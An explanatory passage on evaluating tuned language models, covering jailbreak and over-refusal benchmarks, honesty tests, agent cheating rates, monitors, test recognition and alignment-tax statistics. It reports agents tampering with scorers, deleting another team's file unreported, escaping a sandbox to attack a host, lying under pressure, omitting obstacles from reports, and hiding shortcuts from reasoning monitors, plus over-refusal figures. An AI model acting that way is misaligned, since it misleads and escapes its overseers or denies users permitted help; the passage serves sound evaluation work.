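Harmful compliance means giving real help with a request that the model should refuse. Early tests often counted any reply that was not a refusal, which exaggerated the success of jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their benchmark has 313 prompts that a model should refuse, on subjects such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation, and an AI judge scores each reply as

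Score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model agrees to explain how to forge a passport but gives only a few vague, implausible steps. If both ratings are 0.25, the response scores 0.25, whereas a test that only checks for refusals would record a complete failure of the safeguards.

Many jailbreaks got the model to comply but not to give useful help. The tricks that best overcame refusals, such as translating the request into a language the model knew poorly, also tended to make its answers worse. An evaluator should therefore report the refusal rate and the quality of the help separately, because a model that agrees to everything but helps badly will stop being safe once someone improves it.

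### Over-refusal, and why it belongs in the same table

A model can reduce harmful compliance to zero by refusing everything. Measuring how often it refuses harmless requests, known as over-refusal, reveals this. The most informative test pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. *FORTRESS* (2025), by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, has 500 expert-written harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each with a harmless counterpart. An AI panel grades the replies to the harmful prompts against four to seven yes-or-no questions written for each prompt, producing a risk score from 0 to 100.

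Among models of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14 but refused 21.8% of the benign prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 1.4% of them and had a risk score of 66. OpenAI's o1 came closest to doing well on both measures, with a risk score of 22 and an over-refusal rate of 5.2%. All of these models are now obsolete, but their results show how differently developers balanced risk against over-refusal.

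The invented results below are for a project that tests each model on 200 harmful prompts and their 200 harmless counterparts.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Last release | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Candidate A | 4 of 200 (2%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Candidate B | 16 of 200 (8%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| A program that always refuses | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

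The program that always refuses scores best on the first column alone, and candidate A looks four times as safe as B. The second column shows that A achieves this by refusing many more harmless requests. To choose between A and B, the team also needs to know how common each kind of request is. Suppose 100,000 real requests include 100 harmful ones and 2,000 harmless ones that sound alarming. Model A would then help with 2 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 700 harmless ones, while B would help with 8 and wrongly refuse 120. Choosing A therefore prevents six harmful answers but adds 580 needless refusals. That is worthwhile if the six answers concern nerve agents but not if they concern insults, so the team should break the results down by severity before comparing the models. Averaging the two columns into one "safety score" would hide the tradeoff between harmful answers and needless refusals.

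### Honesty under pressure

The InstructGPT team had settled for measuring truthfulness rather than honesty. The MASK benchmark (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, partly measures honesty. Evaluators first ask the model a question several times in neutral wording and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something else, such as playing the press officer of a company with a secret to protect. MASK counts a reply that contradicts the neutral answer as a lie, and a wrong reply that matches it as an honest mistake.

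On MASK, many leading models of early 2025 lied in between 20% and 60% of cases. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them, so a truthfulness benchmark would have shown progress where MASK did not. In fiction, a model told to play a press officer is arguably following instructions and deceiving nobody. That defence is weaker when a company deploys the model to customers with such instructions, and a written behaviour standard should settle which case a prompt resembles.

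### Misconduct by agents

An agent can give polite, harmless answers and still delete the wrong files. Evaluators test for this by giving agents simulated work with a forbidden shortcut. The largest current public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the startup Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a stated boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

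| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large for margins of error to explain. The order of neighbouring models is less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average can also hide very different behaviour. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, as does a model that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. The first has a specific fault that a developer might fix, whereas the second could cheat anywhere. Gray Swan publishes results for each scenario, so readers can tell these cases apart. It pays for the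 public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

Reward hacking rates from one set of tasks do not carry over to another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and at least one Claude model never took them. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation organisation METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark.

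Rates for single agents may not carry over to teams either, so a company that deploys agents in groups should test them that way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit persisted on a new problem with no teammates' work in view, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen nothing.

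OpenAI's tests of November 2026 show why an evaluator should score an agent's actions and its report separately. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes models that took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to report an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Preference votes could easily reward this fault, because raters who see only the final reports may prefer one that mentions no problems. A team can easily test for it by removing a needed file from some tasks and checking whether the agent reports it missing.

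### Counting misconduct reliably

Evaluators need a way to identify cheating that doesn't depend on agents admitting it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. The institute used an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST took a similar approach to older test records and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found.

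Having people read the flagged runs matters most for well-behaved models. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of real cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If a model cheats in 10 of 10,000 runs, the monitor will flag about 8 of those and 100 honest ones, giving a measured rate of about 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. For a model that cheats half the time, the measured rate would be 40.5%. The monitor alone therefore overstates cheating by models that rarely cheat and understates it for those that cheat often.

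*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by planting shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses them. However, these shortcuts provide no information about cheats the designer did not think of.

### What zero failures can prove

A model that gives no harmful answers to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts may still have a true failure rate well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³¹³. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time comes from

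(1 − p)^313 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/313) ≈ 0.0095

If a model has no failures on about 300 test prompts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests would therefore take about 30,000 prompts with no failures.

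Small differences between models are equally hard to establish. If two equally safe models are tested on the 313 prompts and fail three times between them, all three failures will come from the same model a quarter of the time. A result of zero failures against three is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover new jailbreaks or other languages.

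In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test from the incident to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task stays within its permitted limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards overstepped in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a clear improvement, but if a test like this had 100 runs, finding no violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which is a lot for a company running thousands of agents. A test modelled on a known incident is also more useful for predicting whether similar incidents will happen again than for predicting new kinds of failure.

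Attackers also try repeatedly. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages intended to break models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was broken by 0.3% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone would succeed against it within 100 tries 26% of the time and within 1,000 tries 95% of the time. In the contest, however, success depended heavily on who was trying, since contestants averaged more than 1,200 messages each and only 26% of them broke any model. A rate per attempt therefore overstates the danger from a casual user and understates the danger from a skilled one. Evaluators should also report how many attackers succeeded and how long they took.

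### Safety scores that track general ability

A rising safety score may only reflect a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, tested for this by combining each model's results on standard ability benchmarks into one score, then correlating that score with results on safety benchmarks across many models. TruthfulQA, which the InstructGPT study used, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on "safety" just by training a larger model. Not all safety measures improved with ability, and knowledge useful for making weapons became more of a concern as models improved.

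A safety measure can be useful even if it correlates highly with capability. A more capable model may be better at recognizing a disguised request for poison, which makes potential victims safer whether or not safety training caused the improvement. The correlation matters when a team wants to credit its safety training with the gain. Comparing the model before and after RLHF helps, as does measuring a model's knowledge separately from its behavior, as MASK does. Gray Swan's results suggest that one underlying ability cannot explain every score. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models led on cheating, but Google's newest ones were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

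### Models that recognise a test

The result of a safety test applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the runs it mistakes for real use. The measured rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%, a fifth of the rate users would encounter.

GPT-6 Astra's outputs mentioned being tested more often than its predecessor's did. The publication Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that if a new model gets the same scores as an old one, it has regressed, because the tests have become easier to recognise. This is plausible, but recognising a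 test does not prove that the model would otherwise have acted differently.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critique of that release, objects that counts from everyday tasks cannot support broad claims about a model's alignment. The objection holds for rare, high-stakes situations. But for a company that wants to know how an agent will behave in everyday coding, the simulation is better evidence than an artificial scenario that the model can immediately recognise as a test.

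### Training that hides a behaviour

Developers want to train against any misconduct they detect, but doing so can make their detection method less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often but took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

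An evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would have recorded an improvement. The problem may also arise without such an accident. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, although it broke fewer safety restrictions overall. A project that trains on a monitor's verdicts should therefore keep a second check out of training, preferably one that examines what the agent did to the files, accounts and test programs it could reach. If the monitor's flags fall by half after training but the second check finds as many altered test programs as before, the model has learned to avoid the monitor.

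## Measuring task performance and how it relates to preference and safety

Preference tuning can raise or lower a model's task performance, and preference votes and safety tests may not reveal the change, as InstructGPT's benchmark losses showed. Evaluators therefore run the same benchmarks before and after tuning, with the same prompts, settings and scoring program.

### Comparing the models question by question

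Comparing a model's overall scores before and after post-training can hide large changes. If the model forgets 50 facts and learns 50 others, its accuracy stays the same, but a user who needed one of the forgotten facts is worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right.

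Suppose a company gives its model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, before and after tuning.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 674 | 66 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 210 |

Accuracy fell 1.6 points, from 74.0% to 72.4%. The margin of error comes from the same calculation as for a win rate, except that each question scores −1 if the model's answer went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 otherwise. The average score is −0.016, and the average squared score is 116 / 1,000 = 0.116.

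Standard error = √((0.116 − 0.016²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0108, or 1.08 points

95% interval = −1.6 ± 1.96 × 1.08 ≈ −3.7 to +0.5 points

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. If the company treated the two scores as unrelated, the interval would run from −5.5 to +2.3. Pairing narrows the interval because the questions that are hard for one version are mostly hard for the other. In this example, it narrows the interval as much as tripling the number of questions would.

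Some of the changes are luck, since a model that does not know an answer may guess it once and miss it the next time. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost in this way as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where *k* is the number of options. Here that is 0.26 / 3 × 0.276 = 0.024, so lucky guesses explain about 24 of the 66 losses, and 42 remain. The same correction reduces the 50 gains to 26. It assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options, which real models may not do.

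Two other sources of error are easy to overlook. Questions about the same passage are not independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP. A model's answers also vary from run to run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, gives a typical standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points on the science benchmark GPQA but only 0.2 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Miller advises sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also checks its procedure by comparing two sets of answers from the same model, since finding a difference there would mean the procedure is faulty.

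### Fixing the largest acceptable loss in advance

The company could truthfully report "no significant loss" because its interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of 3.7 points. A small enough test will nearly always find no significant loss, because it is too imprecise to detect a loss.

Drug trials face the same problem when a new medicine only has to be about as good as an old one. Under the US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), researchers set a margin in advance and then check that the whole confidence interval stays within it. If the company had set a margin of 3 points, the model would have failed. With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −2.7 to −0.5 and the model would pass. The company would then know that the model had got worse by an acceptably small amount.

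The margin should depend on the intended use. The FDA usually bases it on how much of the older drug's benefit the new one must preserve. Similarly, a company whose last upgrade raised accuracy by 6 points might set a margin of 3 points, to keep at least half of that gain.

The FDA warns that two drugs will look equally good in a trial where neither works. Benchmarks have the same weakness. If both versions of a model answer nearly every question correctly, or both are only guessing, the benchmark can't show whether one performs worse. With 20 independent benchmarks and no real change in performance, there is also a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The team should therefore specify which few benchmarks it will base its conclusion on before running any.

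### Lost ability or an unreadable answer

Tuning often changes how a model writes its answers, and a scoring program may then mark correct answers wrong. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on preferences about financial filings, using eight random seeds. Partway through training, the model began to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", so its measured average accuracy at extracting details from filings fell from 97.5% to 61.6%. Accuracy was 98.8% with a scorer that accepted both forms.

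A score below random guessing is a strong sign that a model is losing marks for the format of its answers. One model in the RSI Arena study scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option questions on which guessing would score about 25%. It had left out the required last line, "Answer: X", in 1,504 of its 1,584 answers.

Yuan sorts answers into four classes: exact matches, correct answers in another form, wrong answers, and answers that the scoring program cannot read. The evaluator has to fix the rule for accepting other forms before seeing the results, or they may keep loosening it until the drop in accuracy disappears. The team can also repeat the test with an example of the required format in the prompt. If accuracy recovers, the model has kept the ability.

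An unreadable answer is still a failure if other software depends on it. In another of Yuan's tasks, the model had to sort each query by replying with one of five labels, but it sometimes invented its own, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". A program that expects one of the five can't use an invented label, however leniently the answer is scored. A team therefore needs a lenient score to measure the model's ability and a strict score to measure whether the product will work.

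### The alignment tax after 2022

Later studies found that the alignment tax varies greatly from task to task. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their starting checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge and milder in larger models. It also brought substantial gains in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues think many of these gains reflect better use of existing knowledge, since an untuned model often needs a carefully written prompt to draw on that knowledge. Their comparisons cover several kinds of training together, so they do not show how much of the change came from preference training.

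The *Olmo 3* report gives separate scores for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and after two lengths of reinforcement learning with mostly program-checked rewards.

| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
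| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| IFBench (following precise rules) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, AI judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved mathematics, code and chat but made the model slightly worse at following precise rules, and the 7-billion-parameter version showed the same decline. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that decline. By the end of the longer run, however, the model had lost its entire gain on AlpacaEval, the measure closest to human preference.

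Preference tuning probably improved mathematics and code here because of how the developers made the preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that many examples paired an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and simply labelled the strong model's answer as better. Such pairs reward correct work more than matching anyone's taste, but they can still have side effects. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the DPO stage more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement, and later reinforcement learning did not remove it.

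Yuan's results show that the alignment tax can vary widely between tasks within one model. Yuan had set the largest acceptable loss at 5 points in advance. Extraction lost 0.6 points and passed. A task that required structured commands lost 3.5 points, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 5.3, so the loss was real and might have exceeded the margin. The task with five labels lost 30 points. The average loss of 11 points is not close to any of the three. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers, which may be why the task that needed a single short label had the largest loss, but three tasks are too few to confirm this.

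The loss on the label task also ranged from 17 to 45 points depending on the random seed. Two teams that each ran the same recipe once could therefore report very different losses. Yuan's model was small and its preferences were artificial, so the figures do not predict the loss in large assistants.

### Overconfidence and lost variety

Ordinary accuracy scores miss two other costs. The first is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time on answers to which it gives 95% probability, it is overconfident by 25 points. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages these gaps:

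Error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.017 in the base version of Mistral-Nemo-12B to 0.264 in the tuned version, and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. The base models made very few high-confidence errors, while the tuned models gave near-certain probabilities to invented answers.

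Human preferences are only part of the cause of overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training on program-checked answers also increased overconfidence. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) counts lost calibration as part of the alignment tax and restores some calibration, while keeping accuracy high, by blending the tuned model's weights with the base model's.

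The second drawback of tuning is that it can reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 30% of independent attempts. Someone who can check the answers and samples ten of them will find a correct one 97% of the time. If tuning makes all ten attempts follow the same approach, that chance may drop to nearly 30%, even though the score for a single attempt hasn't changed.

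In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, on 15 tasks. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO. The ordinary assistant version lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. The training data seem to matter more than the training method, since the reasoning version learned from only two teacher models.

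Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers add variety too. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. In creative writing, the number of effectively different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. Side-by-side votes cannot reveal this loss, because the judge sees only one story from each model.

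*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces part of the problem to the KL penalty, which lets a majority preference become nearly unanimous, as in the earlier sycophancy example. But narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for a given purpose, and that further supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety as needed.

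### RSI Arena's test of preference, performance and safety

These studies mostly measured performance without asking people which model they preferred. In September and October 2026, Huang and colleagues measured performance, preference and safety on the same models. They used ten frontier AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, as agents that each trained another model. Each agent started from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model, had six days and 1,000 hours of processor time, and chose its own data and methods. All ten used supervised fine-tuning, and six added preference optimisation.

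The researchers then ran 20 benchmarks, 16 for performance and four for safety. They also collected blind votes online and from visitors to COLM 2026, a research conference on language models. NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, served as the reference. In a second stage, each agent received the votes from the 213 to 276 comparisons that included its model and had three more days to improve it. The researchers then repeated both evaluations.

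Benchmarks have different scales, so the researchers converted each score into progress from the base model to the reference:

Progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (reference score − base score)

On IFBench, the base model scored 15.0, the reference 33.3 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 27.7, so the trained model closed 12.7 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 69%. A model's overall progress was the median of its percentages on 12 benchmarks. The researchers left out the other four performance benchmarks because the reference led the base model on them by 10 points or less, or not at all, and dividing by a small gap exaggerates noise.

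After the first stage, progress ranged from 32% to 76%, and models with more progress tended to have higher human ratings. The rank correlation between progress and ratings was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Because there were only ten models, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

Correlation with the human ratings varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.95 for WildBench, on which an AI judge rates chat answers, but only 0.10 for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The overall correlation is therefore partly due to benchmarks that themselves estimate preference. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7% on AIME, far above the reference's 21.7%, but came eighth out of ten in the human ratings. Its long hidden reasoning sometimes used up the space for an answer.

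Length also influenced the votes. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall. Its share was 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Many of the voters were probably researchers, so they may not be typical users either.

### What changed after the agents saw the votes

The table shows each model's progress after the first stage and its change in the second stage. The next column gives the model's style-adjusted human rating minus the reference's, before and after. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

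| Agent that trained the model | Progress | Change in progress | Rating gap to reference | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | +11 | +1 → +7 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | −18 | −92 → −24 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | −2 | −70 → −61 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | −1 | −56 → −46 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | +3 | −156 → −96 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
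| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | +4 | −69 → −83 | 1.2 → 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | +4 | −207 → −35 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | +3 | −113 → −68 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 0 | −112 → −125 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | +1 | −160 → −62 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models improved their rating relative to the reference, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 points. The changes in ratings and benchmarks had a correlation of −0.19, so a model's gain in votes barely predicted whether it had improved on benchmarks.

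The rating gains are uncertain. The ratings rest on 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second, and the reference's own first-stage rating had an interval from 990 to 1,200. Since all ten gaps depend on that one rating, an error of 28 points in it could account for the whole median gain. (It would not affect the correlation, because it would shift all ten changes equally.)

The gains also cannot be credited to the votes alone, because the agents had three more days of training. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did not train on its votes, and its model still made the third-largest gain. A control group of agents with the extra time but no votes would have shown how much the votes added.

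### Why levels can correlate when changes do not

A correlation across models does not mean that raising one measure will raise the other. Taller adults tend to weigh more, for example, but gaining weight does not make an adult taller. After the first stage, the models differed in how well their whole training had worked, and poor training hurts both chat answers and benchmark scores. In the second stage, each agent made narrower changes to a model that already worked.

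Small changes are also harder to measure. If reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is real and not noise, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation is 0.85 for both levels and changes, and the levels have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.9, the observed correlation between levels will be about 0.74. Eight of the ten changes in benchmark progress were between −2 and +4 points, so much of their variation could be noise. With reliabilities of 0.7 for the rating changes and 0.2 for the benchmark changes, the observed correlation between changes would be about 0.32.

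Noise of that size would weaken the correlation but not reverse it, so some of the changes probably had separate causes. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points as its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, while its benchmark progress rose by 4 points. Style control should remove much of length's advantage, but a 61-token answer may also have left out things people needed. The model trained by MiniMax lost 18 points of benchmark progress, largely because it stopped writing the "Answer:" line, which a scoring program uses but voters don't need. Leaving that model out only moves the correlation to about −0.07.

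Ten models are also too few to show that the true correlation between changes is zero. The interval around −0.19 runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.5, which overlaps the interval for the levels. The result is a reason to measure performance again after each round of preference tuning, but it does not show that preference and performance never improve together.

### Safety in the same experiment

The ratings did not predict safety. In the first stage, the rank correlation between a model's style-adjusted rating and its StrongREJECT score, where lower is safer, was about zero, based on the published scores. The correlation between benchmark progress and StrongREJECT score was only about 0.2. People rated Grok 4.7's model second highest, after GPT-6 Astra's, but it scored 34.4 on StrongREJECT, compared with 1.2 for Astra's and 1.0 for the reference. A low score did not rule out excessive refusals.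 Step 5 Preview's model gave no useful help with harmful requests, but it also refused 22.8% of the harmless prompts in FORTRESS, compared with 2.4% for the reference.

The agents' instructions did not mention safety, so the results show how these models can behave when nobody asks them to be safe. Agents told to limit harm might have produced a different pattern.

The largest safety decline was in MiniMax's model, whose StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 while its rating gap to the reference narrowed by 68 points. The training data was the model's own answers to public prompts, not the votes, so human feedback did not directly cause the decline. DeepSeek's model, which trained on answers that voters preferred, made the largest rating gain and became safer on the same test. Each agent trained only one model per stage, so MiniMax's decline may have been an accident of that run. An evaluator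 who looked only at the votes would still have recorded a clear improvement in MiniMax's model, even though it had become much more likely to help with harmful requests.

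## Deciding whether the project succeeded

Human comparisons, intent tests, safety tests and benchmarks often give conflicting results. In RSI Arena, for example, MiniMax's model gained votes while giving much more help with harmful requests. A team needs a rule for turning such results into a decision, and it should write the rule down before seeing the results, because after months of work on a model, people can easily convince themselves that the right rule is one the model passes.

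### A scorecard with mixed results

Suppose a company compares its preference-tuned model with its previous release, using 500 human comparisons, 1,000 intent tests, 400 harmful prompts and a few benchmarks. Before testing, it set the minimum acceptable results shown in the last column.

| Measure | Last release | New model | Change in points (95% interval) | Minimum bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 50% | 60% | +10 (6 to 14) | None |
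| Win rate after style control | 50% | 52% | +2 (−3 to 7) | Whole interval above 45%: pass |
| Intent tests passed | 70% | 74% | +4 (1.7 to 6.3) | No loss above 2 points: pass |
| Harmful compliance | 2% | 5% | +3 (0.8 to 5.2) | At most 3%: fail |
| Benchmark average | 72% | 72% | 0 (−1.2 to 1.2) | No loss above 2 points: pass |

The company could instead combine the results in a weighted average. It might subtract harmful compliance from 100 to get a safety score, then weight the raw win rate, intent, safety and benchmarks at 25% each.

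Last release = (50 + 70 + 98 + 72) / 4 = 72.5

New model = (60 + 74 + 95 + 72) / 4 = 75.25

The average rises by almost 3 points, although the new model helps with harmful requests two and a half times as often as the old one. With these weights, the new model would keep the higher average until it helped with 16% of harmful requests.

Giving safety more weight can reverse the result. If the other three measures share the remaining weight equally, safety needs more than 61% of the total with the raw win rate, but only 40% with the style-controlled one. The company could therefore reach either verdict by choosing its weights and win rate. Averaging also lets a large enough gain for one person offset any harm to another, but a better-formatted answer for one user doesn't compensate someone else who loses their savings to a phishing email.

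When each measure has its own minimum standard, a strong result on one cannot make up for failing another. The new model fails on harmful compliance, so the company does not release it. An average is still useful for choosing between candidates that meet every standard.

Using many bars makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent bars, it will fail at least one 40% of the time. Repeated testing can let a bad model pass. A model with a true harmful compliance rate of 4% would pass the 3% bar on about 19% of 400-prompt test sets, so a team that tried five new sets would get at least one pass nearly two-thirds of the time. The team should keep the number of bars small and report every attempt. It should also set fixed limits for safety. If the rule only required each release to be no more than 1 percentage point worse than the one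 before, harmful compliance could rise from 2% to 7% over five releases without any release failing.

### What the company may claim

The company may say that raters preferred the new model in 60% of comparisons, provided it adds that most of the lead disappeared after adjustment for length and formatting. The style-controlled interval includes 50%, so the votes do not show that people preferred the content. The intent result is stronger. Its whole interval lies above zero, so the company can claim that the model met users' requirements more often on these tests. It can also say that any average loss on the benchmarks is probably no more than about 1 point.

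The results do not show that the model is better aligned overall. Tuning improved intent match slightly but made safety worse, and over-refusal stayed at 6% even though the model complied more often.

The next step is to read the failures. The last release helped with 8 of the 400 harmful prompts, and the new model helped with 20, including 16 that the last release did not help with. If most of those 16 came from one kind of request, such as fraud, the team could add training comparisons on that subject or return to an earlier checkpoint. It should then test the model on new harmful prompts, because a model can learn to refuse the original ones without becoming safer in general. It should also repeat the other tests, since the fix might increase over-refusal or undo the intent gain.

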